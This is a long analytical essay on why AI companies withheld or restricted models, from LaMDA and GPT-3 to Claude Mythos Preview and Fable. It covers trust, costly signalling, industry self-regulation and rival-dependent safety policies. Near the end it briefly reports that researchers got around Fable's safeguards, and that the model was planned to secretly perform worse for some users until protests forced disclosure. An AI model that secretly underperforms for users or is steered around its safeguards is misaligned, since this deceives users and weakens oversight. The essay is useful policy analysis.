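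| Company | Strong support | Moderate support | Weak support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Reputational risk; readiness, for use in Assistant or search | Ordinary-harm concern; cannibalization, as a reason for going slowly | Legal exposure, except perhaps in search; catastrophic-risk concern |
| OpenAI | Ordinary-harm concern, for GPT-2; competition, for secrecy about how it built GPT-4 | Catastrophic-risk concern, for the delay of the GPT-3 paper and part of GPT-4's testing; revenue, for keeping GPT-3's weights | Publicity; reputational risk; legal exposure |
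| Anthropic | None | Catastrophic-risk concern, meaning fear of a race; readiness, for a mass product | Ordinary-harm concern; reputational risk; legal exposure |

Google's grades could change most if it released the records of the Advanced Technology Review Council, the group of executives that ruled on LaMDA, and of the earlier reviews of Meena. Concern about ordinary harm would deserve a strong grade if the records showed that reviewers had named a safety score that would permit a trial and that leaders had promised to accept it. Records of reviewers discussing headlines would confirm the grade for reputation. The grade for cannibalization would rise to strong if a decision to refuse a release included a forecast of lost advertising.

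For OpenAI, the most useful documents would be messages from early 2020 about when to publish the GPT-3 paper. If several people gave fear of a race as the reason for waiting, that would be strong evidence that this fear motivated the delay. Records showing that OpenAI had planned to sell access before it decided to keep the weights private would be strong evidence that revenue motivated that decision.

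The grade for fear of a race as Anthropic's motive depends on a decision that a few people made in the summer of 2022, and a single memo from that time could change the grade. If Amodei told his colleagues in it that a launch would start a race, the grade should rise to strong. If the memo was about a shortage of servers, or about whether to have a product at all, the grade would drop to weak, even if Amodei now sincerely remembers fearing a race.

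## Does the motive matter for trusting a company's restraint?

A company's motive matters most where outsiders cannot check what it does or punish it for doing wrong. The motive determines which events will end the restraint and which harms it never covered. Where well-informed people can inspect a company and make failure expensive, self-interest can keep it careful for decades, as it seems to have done with American nuclear plant operators. Nobody could do this to AI companies between 2019 and 2022.

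### Trusting a company and relying on it

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trusting people, which means counting on their goodwill, from merely relying on their habits, fears or interests. If somebody has poisoned food in a shop, customers can rely on the shopkeeper to take precautions because he wants to protect his profits. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as this does not reduce his profits. People can feel betrayed when their trust is broken, rather than just disappointed, as they are when reliance fails. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who told the time by his regular habits, would have been disappointed if he had overslept, but he would not have let them down.

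Baier added that trusting people usually means leaving some decisions to them. Parents who trust a babysitter do not write instructions for every possible event, but they still expect the babysitter not to paint the nursery purple.

The political scientist Russell Hardin thought self-interest could be a reason for trust. In a passage of his 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness* quoted by InterPARES Trust, he argued that I trust you when I think you value our continuing relationship and therefore have your own reasons to take my interests seriously. This "encapsulated interest", as he called it, describes a company and its regular customers fairly well, but many of the people an AI model can harm are not customers. Someone who receives a phishing email has no relationship with the company whose model wrote it, so the company doesn't have this reason to take the recipient's interests seriously.

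Both theories have critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he enjoys daydreaming about them. He serves the interests they would notice and ignores one they don't know he is violating, so he is reliable but hardly trustworthy. A company could likewise ignore harms to its users that they never discover. Baier's critics point out that people trust strangers without assuming any goodwill. Some philosophers therefore drop the question of motive and treat trust as a judgement that the risk of relying on someone is low.

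Goodwill is also harder to locate in a company than in a shopkeeper. The nearest equivalent is giving people who care about the harm the authority to stop a release. Two of Google's reviewers cared enough about Bard's dangerous answers to recommend blocking it, but they didn't have the authority to do so.

### What ends each kind of restraint

The table shows, for each motive, what would end a company's restraint if that were its only motive. Like the earlier table of expected behaviour, it is inferred from what a company with that motive would find worthwhile.

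| Motive | What would end the restraint | Harms it would not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk concern | A rival's release, if the fear was of starting a race; reassuring tests, if it was of the model itself | Everyday harms, such as spam and bias |
| Ordinary-harm concern | Fixes that work; other models that offer misusers the same help | Harms nobody thought to test for; a faster race |
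| Reputational risk | A rival's release; a public that tolerates scandals | Harms that are hidden, delayed or hard to trace |
| Legal exposure | A legal shield, such as a favourable ruling | Harms that no law covers or that victims cannot prove |
| Cannibalization | A rival's release; a new source of revenue, such as advertising inside the answers | All of them, except by accident |
| Readiness | A better or cheaper model | Misuse of a model that works well |

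A rival's release can remove three of these motives on the same day. Outsiders who judged Google's restraint by the number of reasons it had for withholding LaMDA would therefore have overestimated how likely that restraint was to last.

A company that withholds a model because it isn't ready to sell loses that reason once the model improves. A model that writes nonsense is of little use to customers or fraudsters, and the improvements that make it worth selling also make its phishing emails more convincing. This motive therefore offers the least protection against the most capable models.

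Concern about reputation doesn't cover harms that appear slowly or that, like spam, nobody can trace to the company. If a chatbot gradually makes a lonely user dependent on it, the harm may take months to appear, and the user's family may never blame the chatbot.

Restraint is least useful to the public when a company withholds a model to avoid cannibalizing its own products. A company protecting its search advertising would withhold a harmless chatbot as readily as a dangerous one, and would release either once it could earn as much from it as from search ads.

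### Can outsiders ignore the motive?

One can argue that only incentives and enforcement matter, because governments cannot see into executives' minds but can change the consequences of careless behaviour. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, takes this approach. It expects commercial incentives to significantly influence how AI develops and spreads, and discusses how to align them with American security interests. An inspector who can block a dangerous model doesn't need to know whether its developer is greedy or mistaken.

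Self-interested caution can also be steadier than good intentions. A company still has a valuable brand to protect after its chief executive leaves, whereas people who care about safety can resign, lose an argument or change their minds. Someone who fears an AI race can come to believe that the world would be safer if a careful company led it, a belief that serves that company's commercial interests.

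The events of 2020 to 2023 do not really test this claim. Google, whose strongest motive was probably its reputation, kept its chatbots from general release for about three years, while Anthropic, which probably feared a race, withheld Claude for less than a year, but the difference arose because Google started earlier. Both companies changed course after ChatGPT appeared, so neither motive proved more reliable than the other once a rival had released a chatbot.

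The argument that motive matters starts from Baier's point about discretion. No rule can cover every situation, so someone inside the company has to decide what it requires. Google withheld LaMDA from general release and later launched Bard under the same 2021 rule on language models, because the leaders who applied the rule had come to want a launch.

Someone who believes only in incentives can reply that this rule was weak because Google was policing itself, and that an outside inspector would have had no reason to share its leaders' hurry. But an inspector depends on evidence from the company's own staff, who decide which dangers to test for, how hard to look and which odd results to mention. Even people with a formal right to supervise a company can struggle to get information they can trust. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in May 2024 that she and three other directors had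 fired Sam Altman after deciding they could not believe what he told them, according to Fortune (2024). Toner gave one side of a bitter dispute, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. If she is right, an outside inspector would have found this even harder.

Inspection and trust are partly substitutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that, perhaps beyond some threshold, the more someone monitors and constrains another person, the less they are trusting that person. As inspectors get better at testing models themselves, a company's motive matters less, though it still matters for whatever they can't see.

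### When withholding a model is a costly signal

Outsiders can learn something about a company's motive from what it is willing to give up. A costly signal is an act that shows intent because a company without that intent would not make the sacrifice it requires.

Suppose a company expects to lose profit V by withholding a model. It also expects a benefit B from looking careful, because some customers, recruits and regulators prefer careful companies. A company that cares about the harm places a value H on preventing it, while for a careless company H is zero. The careless company will withhold the model only if B is at least as large as V, and the careful one only if B + H is. So withholding distinguishes the careful company from the careless one only when

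B < V ≤ B + H.

The table shows an invented case in which B is $60 million and H, for the careful company, is $70 million.

| Profit lost by withholding (V) | Careful company | Careless company | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Withholds ($90 million better off, by its own values) | Withholds ($20 million better off) | Nothing |
| $100 million | Withholds ($30 million better off) | Releases (withholding would cost it $40 million) | Which company cares |
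| $200 million | Releases (withholding would leave it $70 million worse off) | Releases (withholding would cost it $140 million) | Nothing |

In the middle row, the careful company has $40 million less in cash than if it had released the model, and the only benefit it gets is preventing harm. A sincere company therefore gives up money to prove its sincerity. The last row shows why a release doesn't prove indifference, since a company can care about harm and still decide that withholding the model costs too much.

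Restraint is weaker evidence that a company cares about people when the company has a famous brand to protect. The large company in the earlier example of brand risk would withhold its chatbot even if it cared about nobody. Outsiders could therefore learn little from Google's restraint about whether Google cared, because an uncaring company with the same brand and advertising business might have done the same. Restraint by a start-up with little to protect is better evidence, if the start-up is giving up something substantial.

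*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) recommends that regulators look for signals closely tied to robust assurances of good conduct. It also suggests that signals might help with a collective problem, in which well-meaning companies can't afford better practices while their rivals ignore them. A larger reward from customers and regulators for visible caution would let more companies afford it, but would also attract companies that don't care. If B in the example rose from $60 million to $120 million, the careless company would withhold the $100 million model too. Outsiders could then no longer tell the two companies apart, though that might not matter to a regulator who only wanted the model withheld.

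### Did OpenAI and Anthropic send such signals?

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to AI companies in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for CSET. They described four ways a signal can be costly. A company ties its hands when it makes a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It sinks costs when it pays for something at the outset, such as testing facilities. Instalment costs, such as those of continuing checks on a system, fall due over time. Reducible costs, such as investment in models whose workings people can understand, come at the start, but the company may recover them later.

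The first two types come from the study of war. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* quotes the political scientist James Fearon, who wrote in 1997 that tying one's hands makes backing down from a challenge more damaging but has no downside if no challenge comes. A company's promise to withhold dangerous models works the same way, because the company gives up nothing until it has one it wants to sell.

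OpenAI published a "system card" with GPT-4, a document describing the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Imbrie and his colleagues found that researchers had received it well, but that it was less successful as a sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI's customers were already using ChatGPT's underlying model, which is presumably why the company saw no need to publish such detailed safety tests for it. Yet ChatGPT's release set off the rush among competitors, so it counted for more as a signal than the system card did, even though OpenAI had not meant it as one.

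The system card was also fairly weak evidence of caution. It took work and exposed faults, but OpenAI gave up far less by publishing it than it would have by withholding GPT-4, so a careless company might well have published one too.

Imbrie and his colleagues judged Anthropic more favourably in the comparison. They wrote that, by delaying Claude until another company had released something similar, Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to cause. They classed the lost revenue as an instalment cost, which Anthropic could not recover, and concluded that the delay had made its commitment to safety more credible.

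There is an obvious objection, which is that a signal needs somebody to receive it. Anthropic disclosed the delay in March 2023, within days of releasing Claude. While the delay lasted, the public could not learn anything from it, and the rumours that reached OpenAI were about a chatbot, not about restraint. (When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, by contrast, it published a 244-page system card at the same time, as the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes.)

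Anthropic's delay can still be evidence of care now, even though it was not a signal then. A company that expects nobody to find out about its restraint gets no benefit from looking careful, so it will withhold a model only if it values preventing the harm at least as much as the lost profit. Secret restraint that later comes to light would be better evidence of care than restraint a company advertises. But Anthropic may always have planned to tell people about the delay, and it did so just as it began looking for customers.

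The delay also fits poorly with CSET's own definition of a costly signal, which is that the sender loses something if it backs down or breaks its word. Anthropic had made no public promise to withhold Claude, so it could have launched the chatbot in September 2022 without visibly backing down from anything. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* does acknowledge that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

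It is also unclear how much Anthropic expected to sacrifice. V in the inequality is the loss of profit a company expects when it decides, which may differ from what it actually loses. Anthropic's leaders could not have known how popular chatbots would become, so they may have thought they were giving up very little, which would put the decision in the first row of the table. The delay is reasonable evidence that they feared a race, but much weaker evidence of what they would do when restraint would clearly cost them a lot of profit.

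The report's verdict is more interesting because Toner was still on OpenAI's board when it came out. A director has little to gain by comparing her own company unfavourably with a competitor, and Toner told an interviewer that her problems with Altman reached a crisis after publication. But by her own account, she had been losing confidence in him for years.

### Chemical makers and nuclear operators

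Self-interested restraint seems to have had mixed results in two older American industries. In both, companies began to regulate themselves after disasters turned the public against them. The chemical industry's programme did not visibly make its members cleaner, but the nuclear industry's appears to have made power plants much safer.

Chemical companies set up Responsible Care in 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s. The companies' trade association required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but set no minimum reduction, so a company could in theory comply by using less office paper. Members graded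 their own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked. They used reports that factories had to file with the US Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of those companies belonged to the programme. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted thousands of times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol, and compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

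Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 of a standard deviation a year. After 1990 the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by only about 2 points. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public attention toward non-members.

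The finding that members did worse is uncertain. When the researchers compared each company only with itself before and after joining or leaving, companies still appeared to do worse as members, but the difference could have been due to chance. Members may also have reported their 1990 emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. It is safer to conclude that the study found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster.

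In King and Lenox's explanation, the companies' motive was to protect a shared reputation, so pollution mattered to them only when it damaged that reputation. A trade association can improve its members' reputation by changing public opinion without reducing their emissions. Membership could act as a "smoke screen" because it made careful and careless companies look alike.

Responsible Care later changed. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the programme said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that effective schemes tend to have outside pressure, impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules. He also cited a federal report that credited his and Lenox's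 research with helping to improve Responsible Care.

The nuclear industry had more of this from early on. Its operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. INPO sends teams that include staff from other operators to inspect each plant. Its reports are confidential, but slides published by CSIS, another Washington think tank, show that its ratings affect a plant's insurance and that its pressure can lead to a shutdown. INPO also shows chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst in a closed session once a year, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

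Self-interest is enough to explain why operators accepted this. The title of *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's history of nuclear safety after the accident, comes from the operators' belief that a disaster at one plant would hurt them all. The blogger Jack Devanney emphasises money. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, operators in effect insured one another, and a plant outside INPO would have found it nearly impossible to get insurance. In both explanations, the operators' self-interest depended on whether reactors actually had accidents.

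INPO also had the backing of a regulator. King and Lenox note that it twice showed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. When a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, its co-chairman said the new body would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

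The evidence for INPO's success is weaker in one respect than the evidence against Responsible Care, because every operator belonged to INPO and there are no non-members to compare them with. In the 1980s a typical American nuclear plant produced about 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power, and since the early 2000s it has produced around 90%. This suggests better management, since plants that break down less often run for longer. But government rules and ownership also changed over the same decades.

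AI companies before 2023 resembled the chemical makers more than the nuclear operators. They judged their own progress, and no insurer or regulator was prepared to act on a bad result. They also competed directly, whereas regulation had limited competition among electricity companies. One AI company's scandal could therefore help another, as when Bard's error about a telescope made Microsoft's chatbot look better. Even the nuclear industry's sense of a shared fate may not extend to newcomers. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place said that INPO had not had much communication with some developers of new reactors, many of whom were building very small ones.

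## Have voluntary limits since 2023 followed the same pattern?

Voluntary limits since 2023 have followed the same pattern in part. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic now have written policies that let their own caution depend on what rivals do, as Google and Anthropic did without a rule after ChatGPT appeared. But Claude Mythos Preview, the best-known model withheld since 2023, fits the pattern less well. Anthropic probably restricted it mainly because it was dangerous. Two months later, the company released a version with safeguards, when it still expected rivals to need at least six months to catch up.

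### From discretion to written thresholds

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a document on how it would manage catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy's promises as "if-then" commitments, which required the company to add stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging DeepMind with its own AI researchers, adopted similar policies within months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have such a policy.

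OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how such a policy works. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training create a known threat. OpenAI tests for this before release, for example by checking whether the model can solve laboratory problems. A model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards before public release, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring users, or limiting access to trusted users. At a higher threshold, "Critical", OpenAI has to stop developing the model until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. A group of OpenAI's safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which top executives can reject.

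This is far more specific than Google's AI Principles, which contained no figures for how safe a chatbot had to be. It is also narrower, because OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The slurs and false answers that kept LaMDA from the public would fall far below that threshold.

The thresholds have left more room for judgement than Anthropic expected. Its models began passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such studies end. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases, but a company in a hurry could have concluded from the same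 results that they were unnecessary.

California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish policies of this kind. Having a policy is no longer entirely voluntary, though the companies still write their own.

### The clauses about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also make some precautions depend on what other companies do, in different ways.

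| Company | Operative words | What rivals would have to do | What the company could then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "we may adjust our requirements" | Release a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, on certain conditions |
| Google DeepMind | "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection" | Offer a similarly capable model with few safeguards | Treat the extra risk from its own release as low |
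| Anthropic | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Come close to Anthropic's abilities without strong safety measures | Go ahead without meeting the standard it recommends for the industry |

OpenAI argues that a rival's careless release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less. It made the same kind of argument about GPT-2 in 2019, when other groups had learned to build similar models. To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has made such a release, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism.

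The argument is sound for one company at a time, but it can go wrong when several companies use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies have models that could help with a terrible attack, and that the chance of such an attack is 1% a year while all three have strong safeguards. If one company drops its safeguards, attackers use its model and the chance rises to 10%. If the second follows, the chance rises to 10.5%, and if the third follows, to 11%. The second and third companies can each truthfully say that they added only half a percentage point. But if the first company later restores its safeguards, it removes only half a point, because attackers can use the other two models. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would slow this loss of safeguards, but it would require little of OpenAI if the rival had almost none.

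Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem", meaning that one company's precautions do much less good if the others don't take them. Its April 2026 framework applies this thinking to individual releases. When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it can consider what other public models can do and how well their developers guard them. OpenAI treats a rival's conduct as grounds for an exception that it must announce, while Google DeepMind treats it as one of several ordinary considerations.

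Anthropic's policy has had a clause about rivals from the start. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version was much broader, applying if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But the clause was in a footnote, and many people believed that Anthropic had firmly promised to pause if it could not keep the risks acceptable.

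Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Its new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says Anthropic "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

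Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was responding to what rivals might do when it gave up the promise. It also gave up the promise because the tests were unclear, the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation, and no single company could provide some of the security that its higher thresholds seemed to call for.

The new policy also reverses the direction of the clause. Anthropic used to make strict promises that it could relax if rivals were careless, but now it makes modest promises and adds stronger ones for certain cases. For example, if it has a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay for as long as necessary to show that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant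 lead. This is roughly what Anthropic did with Claude in 2022, but for far more powerful models.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise its key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, though the policy could easily have seemed binding. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and on balance they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

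Their preference is reasonable, because outsiders can at least plan around an honest policy. In 2021 nobody outside Google could have known that a rival's chatbot would lead Google to abandon its caution. The three companies have now said in advance that a rival could make them less cautious.

### Why did Anthropic limit Claude Mythos Preview?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model could also combine several flaws into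 a single attack, and it did nearly all of this without human guidance.

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. They were to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it wrote.

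Anthropic's written policy did not require this. The policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, and the February rewrite had removed even the earlier references to them. On 2 April, five days before the announcement, Anthropic (2026) had clarified that it was free to take measures such as pausing development when the policy did not require them. So despite the written thresholds, this decision depended on the judgement of a few executives, as the decision about Claude had in 2022.

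#### Danger

Outsiders could check some of what Anthropic said about the danger. It published technical details of flaws that developers had already repaired. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the flaw's description. Once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed since April. A company that was inventing its results would be unlikely to commit to them in this way.

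Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook and Yahoo, called the project "a big deal, and really necessary" in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. He thought that models anyone can download would catch up at finding bugs in about six months, and that every ransomware gang could then use them. The column's author, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, sought outside opinions partly for that reason. Stamos works for a security company and so may gain from public alarm, but his warning was about other developers' future models as much as Anthropic's. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

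#### Computing power

The main rival explanation is that Anthropic did not have enough computers to offer Mythos to everyone. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, raised this possibility within days. In *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, he argues that the main concern for companies with scarce computing power is the other work their machines could be doing. Such a company might well keep its most demanding model for a few customers.

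Ghaffary reports in *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic* that OpenAI took up the idea in a message to investors that week. OpenAI put its own capacity in 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4. The message is weak evidence about Mythos, because OpenAI was citing Thompson on that point and because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public (Quartz, 2026). But Anthropic had been struggling to keep its services online. When Bloomberg asked for comment, Anthropic pointed to a statement about a large new supply of computing power, which did not answer the question.

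The *Financial Times*'s sources also cited a shortage of computing power, while Amodei denied that this was the limiting factor. Both accounts are hard to rely on, because outsiders cannot judge how much the anonymous sources knew, and a chief executive about to seek investment would not want to admit to a shortage.

Project Glasswing was small enough that Anthropic could have run it even if it had far too few machines for a public launch. The project's $100 million buys at most four trillion tokens at Anthropic's prices. Meta's employees alone were using about 60 trillion tokens a month at the time, according to a report that Platformer cites.

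But a shortage does not explain whom Anthropic chose. A company short of capacity can raise its price until demand falls, and sell to whoever will pay. Anthropic instead picked organisations whose software many other people depend on, and let them use the model free at first. Some, such as Amazon and Google, were also its investors and suppliers, so the choice was not purely about defence.

#### Publicity

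The old accusation that AI companies advertise their products by warning about them is more plausible here than it was for Claude in 2022. Anthropic announced this delay at once, with a video and a list of famous partners, while it was considering a sale of shares. It could expect to gain from looking careful, so the delay is weaker evidence that it would sacrifice its own interests for safety.

Thompson sympathizes with people who call Anthropic's warnings marketing, but Fable, the later public version, impressed him so much that he could believe the cautious release was justified. This seems right, because the flaws were real and a warning can be true even if the company enjoys the attention it brings.

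#### What the release of Fable adds

On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, which it described as similar in ability to Mythos Preview. When safeguards detect a request in a dangerous area such as cyberattacks, an older model answers instead. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that, in early data, at least 95% of sessions did not use the older model. On the same day Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* explains that Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 without the strict safeguards on biology and cyberattacks.

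This is the best evidence that danger mattered. The two versions presumably cost about the same to run, so a shortage of computers cannot explain why the public could use only one of them. In October Anthropic still required security professionals to apply for access to the newest Mythos model.

Computing power may still have mattered in April. Anthropic may have had two reasons not to launch Mythos publicly, each sufficient by itself. Even if the model had been harmless, the company might still have had too few machines to offer it to millions of people.

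The date of Fable's release is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's account. On 2 June the company wrote that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards", which as far as it knew no developer, itself included, had yet built. It released Fable a week later. Either the safeguards were nearly finished when it wrote this, or it settled for weaker ones than it had described. Researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around them within days. Anthropic answered that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to such attempts, and that Fable's safeguards were much better than those of any earlier model. Both statements may be true, but in the June post Anthropic had set a higher standard than improving on earlier models.

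A rival's release does not seem to have forced Anthropic to act. In that same post, Anthropic expected many other companies to need 6 to 12 months to build models like Mythos. In this respect the episode differs from the rush of early 2023. Its wish to sell its best model may have been reason enough. Thompson argues in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that companies like Anthropic need direct contact with users to avoid becoming interchangeable suppliers and to collect data that improves their models.

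The US government then imposed its own limit, ordering Anthropic on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees, from using Fable and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for everyone. The Center for AI Safety describes this as the first time the administration had ordered a company to restrict a model. Anthropic objected that the trick had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could find too. This was the argument about rivals again, now used by a company to defend a release. Fable later returned to the market.

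Fable also had a safeguard that showed how closely safety and business interest can coincide. Anthropic at first planned to make the model secretly less useful to people building advanced language models, and it expected this to affect about 0.03% of its traffic. It said it was worried about speeding up developers who might lack adequate safeguards. Critics replied that those developers were its competitors. After protests, Anthropic agreed to tell users whenever the safeguard took effect. Thompson believes that Anthropic is sincere about such reasons, and that this is why they are so effective. If so, even Anthropic's staff might find it hard to say which motive decided a case.

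#### What outsiders could see this time

When Anthropic delayed releasing Claude in 2022, outsiders could not test the model and had no explanation for the delay. In April 2026 Anthropic named the harm it feared from Claude Mythos Preview and said what would have to change before a wider release. More than 50 organisations could try the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model's system card was Anthropic's first for a model it was not offering commercially. A competitor offered a different explanation within days, so people could compare both accounts with what Anthropic did next.

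The most useful records are still private. An internal estimate of the number of machines needed for a public launch would show whether a shortage of computing power alone could have prevented it. Minutes of the meeting that approved Fable would show whether Anthropic had lowered its standard.

### OpenAI's restricted models are also products

OpenAI restricted access to two specialised models in 2026, GPT-5.4-Cyber for security work and GPT-Rosalind for biological research. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) summarises a *TIME* article that cited GPT-Rosalind and Mythos as examples of companies limiting their most capable models because the same abilities can be used to help or harm.

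These restrictions follow from OpenAI's written policy more directly than the limits on Mythos followed from Anthropic's. OpenAI's framework has a threshold for cyberattacks, and it includes "trust-based access" as a safeguard. This is meant to reduce harm by limiting a dangerous ability to people who are unlikely to misuse it.

But OpenAI also sells this access. A security firm or a drug company may pay well for a model that answers questions the ordinary version refuses, and vetting customers makes the product both safer and more exclusive. As with GPT-3 in 2020, restricting access serves both safety and revenue, so it is hard to infer OpenAI's motive from the decision. Mythos also became a paid product once the free credits ran out.

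OpenAI gave up less than a company that withholds a model from everyone, because it could still earn money from the customers it approved. Its motives would be easier to judge if it published how many paying customers it had turned away. A company gives up revenue when it rejects profitable applicants because it cannot verify what they will do with a model, but if it approves nearly everyone who can pay, its restrictions are mostly a way to charge more.

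### Calls for limits on everyone

In 2026 the companies began to ask for limits that would also bind their rivals. On 4 June Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI. It indicated that it would not pause alone, because that would let the least cautious developers catch up.

In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported it. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives details. He wants laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put independent evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. He also suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

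Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on 30 November, according to The Next Web. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to work with them but argued that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it.

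These proposals amount to an admission that restraint by one company achieves little. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already said so in their policies, and Semafor reported that the heads of both had recently suggested that no company could slow down without regulation. Williams and Freund had pointed out in the spring that a company that believed this ought to campaign harder for strong rules. Amodei's November plan largely meets that criticism.

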